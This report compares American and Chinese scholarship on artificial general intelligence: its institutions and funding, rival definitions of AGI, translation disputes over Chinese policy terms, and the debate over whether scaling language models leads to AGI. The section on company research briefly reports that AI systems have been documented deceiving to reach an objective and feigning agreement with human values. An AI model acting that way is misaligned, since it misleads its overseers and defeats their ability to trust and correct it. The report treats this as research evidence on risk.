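# American and Chinese academic scholarship on artificial general intelligence and its governance

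## Who writes about AGI in the two countries

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Most of the companies closest to building it are American or Chinese. Scholars in both countries write about it for readers who include their own governments. The scholars are computer scientists, lawyers, economists, philosophers and specialists in international relations, and a few are former officials.

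The definition of AGI is loose and disputed. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a phrase *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes when describing the leading companies' ambitions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets a much lower bar, roughly the intelligence of the median person. The usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean merely general-purpose AI.

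Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly all domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its current form. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, by Müller and Bostrom, repeats his 2014 definition and the old conjecture that a machine of human ability could build a better machine, which could then build a better one still.

Today's leading AI systems are built on large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers improve them by scaling, which means using bigger models, more data and more computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that a growing share of recent improvement comes after the initial training, when developers refine a model or let it compute for longer before it answers. Frontier AI means the most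 capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose this status within months.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its designers intend, though whose intentions should count is not fully settled. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and say the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. They also distinguish safety (a system is unlikely to cause harm) from security (it can withstand interference such as a cyberattack). Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both.

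### What counts as policy-relevant scholarship

Policy-relevant scholarship is work that bears on a decision a government could make and sets out its evidence or reasoning fully enough for an outsider to check. Work can qualify whoever employs its author. A minister's speech fails the second condition, and a proof about learning algorithms usually fails the first. Much writing on AGI is borderline.

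This report counts published studies from RAND, an American research organisation that began in 1946 as a project of the US Army Air Forces, as scholarship because they lay out their methods and sources. Some academics would exclude them because, by RAND's own account, requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its research questions, but a sponsor who chooses the question doesn't thereby choose the answer. RAND's classified studies are excluded because outsiders can't check them. Its work on AGI is less tied to government clients than its name might suggest, since its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI initiates its own research and funds it with RAND's operating income and philanthropic gifts.

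Papers by company researchers are harder to classify as scholarship. Anthropic and OpenAI have documented AI systems that deceive to reach an objective or feign agreement with human values. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, treat those reports as part of the accumulating evidence on catastrophic risk. Such a paper counts as scholarship if it describes the experiment well enough for someone else to try it. But the researchers' employer sells the thing under study, which is a reason to discount reassuring results and also to be careful with alarming ones, since they can advertise how powerful a product is.

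Chinese state-affiliated institutes also publish white papers. The best known of these institutes is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a large think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translated the first half of CAICT's 2025 report on AI safety and security governance for his newsletter, ChinAI. Such white papers can combine technical findings with official policy. The findings are scholarship if the institute shows how it reached them, but the restated policy is a government document, so citing the whole paper as "Chinese research" blurs the two. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a November 2025 report on frontier risk for the World Internet Conference, a forum that China's internet regulator organises,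 with about 40 expert contributors, according to AI Safety in China, an English-language newsletter. Having named authors brings that report closer to scholarship than an unsigned white paper, despite its host.

A professor's newspaper essay usually falls outside academic scholarship. In February 2025 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now heads a centre at Tsinghua University, wrote in the *South China Morning Post* about the launch of China's AI safety association. Her essay takes positions but gives readers little to check. It is good evidence of what a well-connected person in Beijing wanted an English-speaking audience to hear, so it belongs in any account of influence.

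### American institutions

American work on AGI comes from technical groups in universities, from policy centres in universities, and from independent think tanks.

The University of California, Berkeley has one of the older technical groups, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $11,955,246 to the center over five years for research and student training on potential risks from advanced AI. The people who read such a group's work are mostly other computer scientists. Officials usually learn of the results second-hand, through testimony or syntheses like the *International AI Safety Report*, whose senior advisers included Berkeley's Stuart Russell. Young authors can earn the usual academic rewards and enter a job market that pays very well.

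Working with Chinese colleagues carries a risk specific to this subject. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars organisations under US jurisdiction from trading with the academy or transferring technology to it. The rule does not forbid non-commercial contact. But as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out, nobody can be quite sure what counts as non-commercial in a technical field like AI, and a cautious university will avoid even some contact that is allowed.

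University policy centres write directly for officials. Stanford's DigiChina project analyses Chinese technology policy for English readers. At Princeton, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write about AI's social effects for both their peers and a general audience. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), founded in 2019, is the most closely tied to Washington, and its research agenda comes partly from policymakers' questions and partly from its own staff. Its money comes from outside the university. Its third round of funding, a $42 million grant from Open Philanthropy, brought its total to more than $100 million and was enough to fund it through 2025.

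CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor above $10 million. Google.org and the Musk Foundation each gave between $1 million and $10 million. Microsoft, Apple and Scale AI gave smaller sums, and the chipmaker Nvidia gave less than $15,000. Several firms with a direct stake in AI policy therefore help fund research on it. To manage conflicts of interest, CSET requires staff to declare outside interests, and managers review the register regularly. An analyst with a conflict may have to step back from a project.

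RAND is by far the biggest of the think tanks named here. In *How We're Funded*, it reports revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 fiscal year. The federal lines add up to about $334 million, or 71 percent, and more than half of that came from the defence, national security and homeland security agencies. Contributions and foundations supplied about a fifth of total revenue, and private companies less than one percent. The AGI centre, a small part of RAND, has run hundreds of simulations in which policymakers, executives and academics play through a crisis caused by advanced AI. RAND's website lists 75 publications and commentaries under the centre's name.

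The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace takes no institutional positions, so its scholars can and do disagree in print. According to its page *Support Carnegie*, donors may not approve drafts or influence findings, though the board may occasionally let a donor stay anonymous. The past and present supporters listed in its *Technology and International Affairs* include companies (Amazon Web Services, Facebook, Cisco), foundations, and the foreign ministries of Australia and Estonia. Carnegie's China AI Initiative relies on Chinese-language sources and fieldwork, and one of its two directors also convenes unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. Other Washington institutes start from national security. *Red Lines* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, is about the threat that Chinese AI poses to the United States.

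Think-tank authors stand to gain access to officials and, quite often, a government job, but they can also lose their audience. The Trump administration rescinded the previous president's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025 and began to shift the government's message from safety to opportunity. Analysts who had spent two years writing for safety-minded officials had to find new readers or change how they framed their work.

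Open Philanthropy has funded Berkeley, CSET and RAND. In October 2023 it gave RAND $10.5 million to spend at the discretion of RAND's president, and part of the money went to a new centre for China studies. None of this shows that a grant changed a finding, and RAND and Carnegie both deny donors any say over results. But a foundation worried about advanced AI has helped decide which questions have staff working on them. Sceptics of AGI reasonably say that philanthropy partly explains the volume of American writing on its risks.

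### Chinese institutions

In China the state backs nearly all of the institutions, and they differ mostly in how close they are to a ministry.

Tsinghua University in Beijing is the centre of Chinese scholarship on AGI and its governance. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), leads its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and a newer College of AI. Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy, leads the Institute for AI International Governance, which advises on Chinese rules and studies those of other countries. Fu Ying's Center for International Security and Strategy has held long-running talks on AI and security with American think tanks. Yao's institute writes for computer scientists, Xue's for officials and foreign governance experts, and Fu's for diplomats.

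Peking University has alignment researchers and, through the computer scientist Zhu Songchun, close ties to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. That institute is one of several in Beijing outside the universities. Another, the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, trains models and runs a conference where much of the field meets. A third, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, appears to evaluate Chinese models for safety. Its director, Zeng Yi, is also a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main organisation for natural science. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences is the counterpart for law, economics and the humanities. Its legal scholars have produced an expert draft law, which is a full statute proposed without official force.

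Shanghai has its own cluster of institutions. Fudan University has a centre on global AI governance that publishes partly in English. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), written by two of the centre's research assistants, explained that report to readers within weeks of its release. Tongji University contributes lawyers and philosophers. Shanghai AI Laboratory does the most technical safety work of the group and accounts for about one in ten papers in a database of Chinese research on frontier safety. It also builds a family of language models, so it both develops AI and studies its safety, as American company labs do, but with backing from the state instead of shareholders.

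Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that keeps that database and writes the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, is unusual in this group because it is a social enterprise outside the state system. Its output is unusually useful to foreigners. Besides regular briefs, *AI Safety in China* carries Concordia's annual survey of the field, whose latest edition came out in July 2026, and results from a platform that tracks the risks of frontier models. Concordia depends on connecting Chinese and foreign experts, so it has some interest in showing that such connections are worthwhile, which is a reason to read its selection of evidence with care but not to ignore it.

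China has few organizations like Concordia because there is little private money for them. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* traces the shortage to two 2016 laws. The Charity Law places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and donors mostly keep to approved causes such as health and education. The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, supervised by the public-security authorities. Before the law, many Chinese nonprofits got 80 to 90 percent of their funds from abroad, but in the years after it, about the same share came from domestic sources. Chinese charities received roughly $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. ChinaTalk's rough estimate of Western philanthropy for AI safety is $250 million to $600 million a year, and even the low end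 is far more than anything comparable in China.

A Chinese graduate who wants to work on AI risk can look for a poorly funded doctoral place or one of the few posts in state-backed bodies, where safety is one duty among many. An American with the same interest can join a small nonprofit and spend years on an idea that no official yet cares about. These career options probably explain more of the difference in what the two communities publish than national attitudes to risk do.

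Chinese scholars who publish mainly gain standing with the state, which can bring advisory posts and places in international delegations. Singer and colleagues call academics one of the main channels for policy ideas in the Chinese system. They also describe a constraint on research priorities, which stay in line with national objectives because university presidents are generally party officials. DigiChina notes that the institutes in China's AI safety association are all subject to state supervision. Formal review has also grown. AI Safety in China reported that measures issued by ten Chinese government bodies in April 2026 require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects.

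Yet expressing alarm about AI does not in itself endanger a career. At a major conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao warned that humanity would be eliminated if it did nothing about AI, and that same year Xi Jinping sent him a public letter praising his scientific work. Yao is one of China's most eminent scientists, so his case is weak evidence of what a junior lecturer could safely say, and even weaker evidence that scholars can safely criticize government policy.

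### People who cross between science and policy

A few people in each country carry ideas between laboratories and governments. Americans usually do this by changing jobs. Jason Matheny worked at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, then at CSET and the White House, before becoming president of RAND. Open Philanthropy cited that record when it gave RAND money to spend at his discretion.

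Chinese scholars in this field tend to hold several posts at once. Xue Lan runs his institute at Tsinghua while advising the State Council, China's cabinet, and he chaired the expert committee behind the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms for AI. Zeng Yi has sat on a national AI governance committee and the United Nations' advisory body on AI while running a laboratory. Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs the national working group on AI safety standards, with an expert from CAICT among his vice-chairs, according to AI Safety in China. Fu Ying is closer to the American pattern, having left the foreign ministry before taking a university post. With so few cases, the contrast is only a tendency, but it matters for reading their work because Xue and Zhou publish while serving as advisers, whereas an American in Matheny's position can usually write more freely between government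 jobs.

Scholars in Canada and Britain are relevant here only through joint work or influence. The clearest case is the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs it, and the British government's AI Security Institute provides most of the secretariat. Its contributors include Russell, Narayanan and Kapoor from the United States, and Yao, his Tsinghua colleague Zhang Ya-Qin and Concordia AI's Kwan Yee Ng from China. The report lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated members of its expert advisory panel, although many of its writers came from American universities.

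## What AGI means in each country

Two researchers can agree on everything an AI system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because their definitions measure different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applied several definitions to the claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions that count performance on tasks. It failed under definitions based on graded levels, tests modelled on human psychology, or how efficiently a system learns. It could not be judged under economic definitions without data on how much labour the systems had replaced. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the results illustrate the disagreement but do not measure it.

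### The definitions in English

The simplest definition of AGI requires human-level performance across tasks. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), an IBM explainer, describes a system that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across any task". *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a CSET study, requires only most human cognitive skills across a wide range of tasks. A single weakness would disqualify a system under the first definition, but not necessarily under the second. Neither definition specifies which humans to compare the system with, and the median person is a much easier standard than a specialist.

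OpenAI's standard of "most economically valuable work" measures performance at jobs rather than cognition, so the evidence for it would have to come from workplaces, not a test. It also leaves open whether physical work counts. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered a cruder standard, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. This objection defeats the profit standard but is much weaker against OpenAI's published definition, because the iPhone doesn't outperform people at most jobs.

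Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed graded "Levels of AGI" in 2023. The levels rate a system's performance, in percentiles, separately from the range of tasks it covers. According to Aguilera Briones, the researchers placed frontier language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and said that a higher level, "Competent AGI", matches what most people had previously meant by AGI. No public system had reached that higher level. A scale like this avoids the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI, though people can still disagree about which level should count.

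The most detailed American proposal comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and 32 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. They define AGI as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their measure is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human test results. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. The group chose ten broad abilities, weighted them equally and described tasks for testing them. A system that solves all the tasks scores 100 percent and counts as AGI. They then graded two OpenAI models.

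| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction and planning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
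| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for long-term memory storage matter most. Neither model could keep what it had learned from one conversation to the next. Users get around this by giving a model long documents or connecting it to a search tool, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that these workarounds hide the weakness without fixing it. They also warn that their total score can mislead, since a system could score 90 percent and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. They chose to weight the ten scores equally, and their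 sample questions are in English. The scores are old by now, but researchers still use them, as in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026).

That paper also compares the ten abilities with a longer list of 16 from the psychological literature, which includes smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out the body because they wanted to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

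Other researchers think a list of abilities is the wrong approach. François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system picks up skill at unfamiliar tasks, and built the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure it. People solve them easily, while the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 percent of the private set. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang of Temple University similarly defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Under either definition, what a system already knows counts for little.

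### What *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean

The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* can mean either "general" or "all-purpose". CSET published both readings in January 2025. Hannas and colleagues translated the term as "general artificial intelligence" and defined it as AI at or above human level. *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025), a translated interview with Zhu Songchun, introduces it as "general purpose artificial intelligence" and then mostly shortens this to "general AI". In a note, the translator explains that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI, not one that resembles human cognition.

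Chinese academics often add the English letters "AGI" to make their meaning clear. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *从基础智能到通用智能* ("From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence"), write *tongyong rengong zhineng* followed by "AGI" and distinguish it from generative AI, which produces text and images. Some use a different Chinese term. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*, wrote about the security risks of *qiang rengong zhineng*, literally "strong AI", but the article's English title uses "Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese abstract also adds "AGI" after "strong AI", so the English title is not a translation error. Searching Chinese titles only for *tongyong rengong zhineng* would miss the article.

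Official texts are harder to interpret. On 28 April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member top policy body, met to discuss the economy. The published summary called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to preventing risks, and for a good environment for innovation. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, notes that no earlier Politburo summary had promoted such systems, and translates the term as "general artificial intelligence". The Hong Kong newspaper article *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* used "AGI", which it explained as a more powerful version of current AI.

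Chinese readers also had to guess what the term meant. The state-run *Economic Daily* defined it as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which is broad enough to cover many kinds of system. In a note from the day of the meeting, *政治局会议有哪些值得关注？* (2023) ("What in the Politburo meeting deserves attention?"), a brokerage explained the term as AGI, meaning machines that think like people and do many kinds of work. It then pointed investors to smart cars, smart home appliances and technology for elderly care.

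In May 2023, Beijing's city government was already treating large models as *tongyong rengong zhineng*. It used the term in the title of a set of measures dated 23 May, and one heading reads 系统构建大模型等通用人工智能技术体系. The character 等 (*deng*) after "large models" marks them as an example of a wider class. Hannas and colleagues therefore translate the phrase as "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems", and China Justice Observer, a legal website, has "such as large-scale models".

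The city's own English version breaks that link. The Beijing Municipal Government (2023) promises to "Create Large Models and Technological Systems for Orderly AGI Development", which makes large models a step towards AGI. The city also plans to use "AGI technologies" in government services, medical guidance, driverless cars and customer support at banks. Nobody had human-level AI in 2023, so "general-purpose AI" is clearly the better translation of those passages. But "AGI" fits well in item 11, which calls for new paths through general intelligent agents, brain-inspired systems and embodied intelligence (AI that acts through a physical or simulated body). The drafters used one term for both products they could buy that year and a distant research goal.

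Other translators use different terms. China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023) uses "general AI". CSET's translation of the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024) uses "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence" in the title of the same measures. An English reader could easily mistake these for separate policies.

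### Song-Chun Zhu's definition

Zhu Songchun, who publishes in English as Song-Chun Zhu, returned to China in 2020 after 28 years in the United States and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). In his case, "general purpose AI" is the wrong translation of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. BIGAI's brochure *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards Artificial General Intelligence", 2026) gives AGI as the term's international name, and the institute's logo works the letters A, G and I into the character *tong*.

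In the interview that CSET translated, Zhu gave three requirements for AGI: it must be able to complete unlimited tasks, not only those listed in advance; notice for itself what needs doing; and act on its own values rather than passively follow data, as today's systems do. The definition has spread beyond his institute. *通用人工智能的现实困境* (Liu Wei, 2024), an article in a Chinese philosophy journal, describes these three features as the general understanding of AGI.

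*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which Zhu co-authored, argues that a general system must handle infinitely many tasks, because if 100 tasks do not make a system general, then 101 do not either, and so on for any number. The same reasoning would prove that no number of grains makes a heap. It shows that "general" has no sharp boundary, which is a much weaker claim than that a general system must handle infinitely many tasks.

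Peng and colleagues' case for self-generated tasks is better. A household robot may come across a crying baby without instructions for what to do, and no designer can write rules for every such event. The robot needs some way to pick a task worth doing, and Peng and colleagues think it should pick according to its values. By values they mean preferences that hold across tasks, such as tidiness over mess or cooperation over competition. They add two further features: an understanding of cause and effect, and embodiment, for which a virtual body is enough.

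They also define a task formally, as a pair T = (ϕ_initial, ϕ_target). Each ϕ is the set of all world states in which k chosen features have the required values, {s | f_i(s) = t_i, i = 1, …, k}. For the task of filling a cup, the starting set contains every scene with an empty cup and the target set every scene with a full one, whatever else is in the room. Features can be social as well as physical, such as what another person believes about where the cup is. A computer can generate an unlimited number of new tasks by sampling different starting and target states.

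The Tong test applies this in a simulated three-dimensional world. Testers rate an agent on vision, language, reasoning, motor skills and learning, each on five levels based partly on the milestones of infant development. A sixth rating covers values, from survival up to the good of the group. To test values, they give the agent no goal. They might leave a cup at the edge of a table and watch whether the agent moves it somewhere safer. They build new scenes each time so that the agent can't memorise the answers.

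Peng and colleagues concede that nobody can run infinitely many tasks and that testers must use a sample, so the test can't show that an agent meets the first requirement of Zhu's definition. Moving a cup is also weak evidence of an agent's values, since the agent might have learned only that testers like cups to be moved. Ben Goertzel, an American AGI researcher, seems about right when he says in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* that standardised tests of this sort are useful as long as nobody treats them as definitive measures.

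BIGAI's main test subject is Tongtong, a simulated little girl who lives in a virtual home. In *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhu put her at the level of a child of three or four. The 2026 brochure puts her at five or six. The institute built both the agent and the test, so these ages are weak evidence of her ability, but they illustrate how Zhu's definition of AGI differs from the American ones. Zhu describes possible AGI systems as points in a space defined by architecture, skills and values. On this view a system can be AGI at a child's level, so he can call Tongtong the first AGI agent without claiming that she matches an adult. Hendrycks and colleagues would apply the term only to a system that matches a well-educated adult.

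The two definitions differ more on values. A machine that could do everything a well-educated adult can, but wanted nothing, would be AGI under Hendrycks's definition but not under Zhu's. Peng and colleagues go further and list alignment with human values among the basic features of AGI. Taken literally, that would exclude a highly capable machine with hostile values, even though this is the kind of machine a government would most need a term for.

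In the interview in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu complains that most people at companies who talk about AGI use the term to raise money. The complaint is fair, although his own institute's brochure promotes a firm that is building an "AGI" chip and has raised nearly 100 million yuan. Lu (2026) complains more mildly in *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition* that industry and technical communities mostly set the definitions, without academic consensus.

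### One model under every definition

A leading model of late 2026 has proved major theorems, but it has no body and does not go on learning from what it does after its training ends.

People learn on the job, so a model that doesn't is not AGI if the term means human-level ability at any cognitive task. It may well qualify if AGI means having most cognitive skills. Hannas and colleagues list continual learning as an example of such skills, but they do not require a system to have every one.

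The Hendrycks test does not count the missing body against the model, but the missing memory caps its score at 90 percent, so it is not AGI. The theorems add nothing to its mathematics score, because the scale stops at what a well-educated adult can do, and GPT-5 already had full marks in 2025. This is odd, though Hendrycks could fairly reply that AGI is about breadth. DeepMind's levels give a similar result. The model would rate extremely high in one field, but its general level would depend on everything else it can do, and a proof is poor evidence of that.

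Under OpenAI's definition, whether the model is AGI remains open until someone measures how much paid work it can do better than people. Proving theorems would count for little, because few people do it for a living. If physical work counts, the model could fall short because it has no body, even if it outperformed every office worker. Under the profit standard, it could qualify on sales alone.

Chollet's definition is hard to apply to a model that proves an open problem. The proof looks like skill at a new task, since an open problem is unfamiliar by nature, but whether the model meets the definition depends on how much data and practice it needed. Wang's definition is harder to meet for a model that stops adapting when its training ends.

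For Zhu, the missing body is a smaller obstacle than it seems. *TongSIM* (2025), which describes BIGAI's simulator, placed existing models in a virtual home and tested them on eight types of household task, such as setting a table or packing luggage, using only prompts and no retraining. To help them, the models were given a written list of the objects and their locations along with camera images. A theorem-prover that can process images could get a virtual body the same way. It would more likely fall short for Zhu because people chose the theorem and told it to start. If it began to pick its own problems because it cared about them, Zhu would count that heavily, while Hendrycks would not count it at all.

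### How far translation supports the claim that Beijing seeks AGI

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, argues that Chinese policy has pursued AGI since 2017. Much of Johnson's case depends on the translation of a few phrases, though the wider dispute is also about money and priorities.

Johnson starts with the national AI plan of 2017, which mentions "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and AI with "strong generalization capabilities". The first phrase contains *tongyong rengong zhineng*, but "general" could as easily describe the mathematical models. The second is even weaker evidence, because in machine learning generalisation ordinarily means performing well on data the system hasn't seen. Peng and colleagues expressly separate that from the ability to take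 on new tasks, which they think AGI needs. Johnson also contradicts his earlier statement a page or so later, when he writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term by name.

He then argues that the 2017 plan built AGI into the label "new-generation AI", so later uses of that label include AGI too. His reading of Xi Jinping's April 2025 speech to the Politburo depends on this. In the official summary, *坚持自立自强 突出应用导向 推动人工智能健康有序发展*, Xi refers to "new-generation AI" and calls for breakthroughs in basic theory, while the headline stresses practical application. But even if the 2017 plan did include AGI, a label for a whole field can't show which part of it the leadership wants most.

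Johnson's evidence is stronger for local governments, which have used the term itself since 2023. Item 11 of the Beijing measures supports him, but most of his other examples don't. They include a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition" in Inner Mongolia with more than 120 companies, and a similar contest in Anhui province, where some winners could get subsidies if they set up locally. These sound like ordinary efforts to attract business, and "general-purpose AI" describes them better.

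Johnson's last premise rests on two documents from 2025. In June, the industry ministry told officials to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models", and Johnson concludes that AGI had entered the core of industrial strategy. But the Chinese phrase contrasts *tongyong* ("general") with *zhuanyong* ("special-purpose"), so *tongyong* almost certainly means "all-purpose" here. He also quotes passages on AI agents, scientific models and an "intelligent economy" from the State Council's August "AI+" plan, but "AGI-adjacent" and "applied AGI" are his own descriptions of them.

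The Chinese government may still be interested in AGI, since a government can pursue it under another name. The city of Beijing and two national ministries support BIGAI, which uses the English letters AGI for its goal. This is Johnson's best evidence, and it hardly depends on translation. But BIGAI is only one institute, and Zhu means something unusual by the term. Heide concludes more modestly from the 2023 documents that Chinese policy was moving towards the kind of technology DeepMind and OpenAI were building. That conclusion holds whichever English term is used.

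## Whether language models lead to AGI, and how soon

A government that wants AGI, whatever it calls it, has to decide which research to fund. American companies have bet mostly on large language models. Several of China's best-known AI scientists have said that language models alone will not lead to AGI, and analysts at CSET think this skepticism could give China an advantage. People who think language models will stall also usually expect AGI later.

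### The case for scaling

The case starts from a regularity. As a language model gets bigger and trains on more text, it gets better at predicting the next word, along a curve that developers can plot in advance. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average prediction error, N is the number of adjustable values in the network (its parameters), and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large the model, since nobody can fully predict what people write. A and B are constants, and the exponents α and β came out at roughly 0.3. At that size, halving the part of the error that depends on model size takes a model eight to ten times bigger. In a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count such scaling laws among the forecasting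 inputs with a genuine predictive signal. But the formula describes only how well a model predicts text.

The case for scaling therefore also depends on prediction producing reasoning. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, thinks it does, and credits the idea to his former student Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist. Roughly, the argument is that a model can't reliably predict the last line of a proof unless something in it follows the proof. Hannas and colleagues replied in their 2025 study that no theory gives a reason to expect this. They added that some of the sudden "emergent" abilities reported in large models were artefacts of scoring. If a test gives marks only for a perfect answer, a model that improves steadily will seem to improve suddenly. This is a good point about measurement, but it hardly weakens the case for scaling, since steady improvement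 is easier to plan around than sudden jumps.

Building larger language models also requires a continuing supply of text, chips and money. In Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* (2026), Yang Yanqing of ShanghaiTech University and An Xu, an AI observer, warn that usable human writing could run out within years. They add that errors build up when models train on unchecked machine-written text, and that disappointing returns could weaken the business case. If each halving of the error requires a model many times bigger, such shortages would come quickly.

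Finally, other kinds of training have to teach whatever prediction doesn't. This premise has become more important. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) describes the effect of reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model for reaching answers that someone can check. Between January and October 2025, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 10 percent to about 25 percent, largely without larger training runs. So language models could lead to AGI even if size alone isn't enough.

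### The objections, and how they have aged

Critics in both countries make much the same complaints. Most of the statements quoted here date from before 2025, and some have aged badly.

Some critics object that language models have no grounding in the physical world. The models learn from the order of words, without touching or moving anything, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua doubts that they can "truly understand the physical world". Developers now add images, video and sound, but Hannas and colleagues argue that new kinds of input don't fundamentally add to a model's intelligence. They give little support for this claim, which is also hard to reconcile with the original objection, since a model that learns from video has at least some exposure to how objects behave.

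The most common criticism of language models was that they reason poorly. Zhu Songchun said that they lack causal and mathematical reasoning, and Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, said that their logic was poor. The criticism of their mathematics is now out of date. In November 2026 Claude, Anthropic's language model, and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In January 2025 Hannas and colleagues had argued that language models lacked a core "reasoning engine" and that better prompting would not give them one. That view is now hard to defend if a reasoning engine is whatever produces correct reasoning.

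Whether language models can reason about causes is less settled. Someone who only watches a street will notice that umbrellas and wet pavements go together. Opening an umbrella on a dry day shows that umbrellas don't cause rain. A model that only reads can't run that test, though it can read about other people's tests. The proofs provide little evidence on this question, because a proof involves no experiment.

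Zhu can fairly reply that his claim was that enlarging the existing models would not produce general intelligence, and that developers have since done much more than enlarge them. But he also founded his institute on the premise that language models were a dead end, and the 2026 results are strong evidence against that.

Critics are right that language models use data and energy inefficiently. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the trillions of words and word fragments in a model's training text. But this doesn't show that language models can't lead to AGI, since an inefficient AGI would still be AGI. The inefficiency matters most to a country that is short of chips.

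Forgetting is the objection to language models as a route to AGI that has held up best, since leading models still don't learn from the work they do after deployment. When a network trains on new material, it changes the same connections that hold its older knowledge, so it can lose that knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ji Rongrong of Xiamen University called solving this problem the key to AGI.

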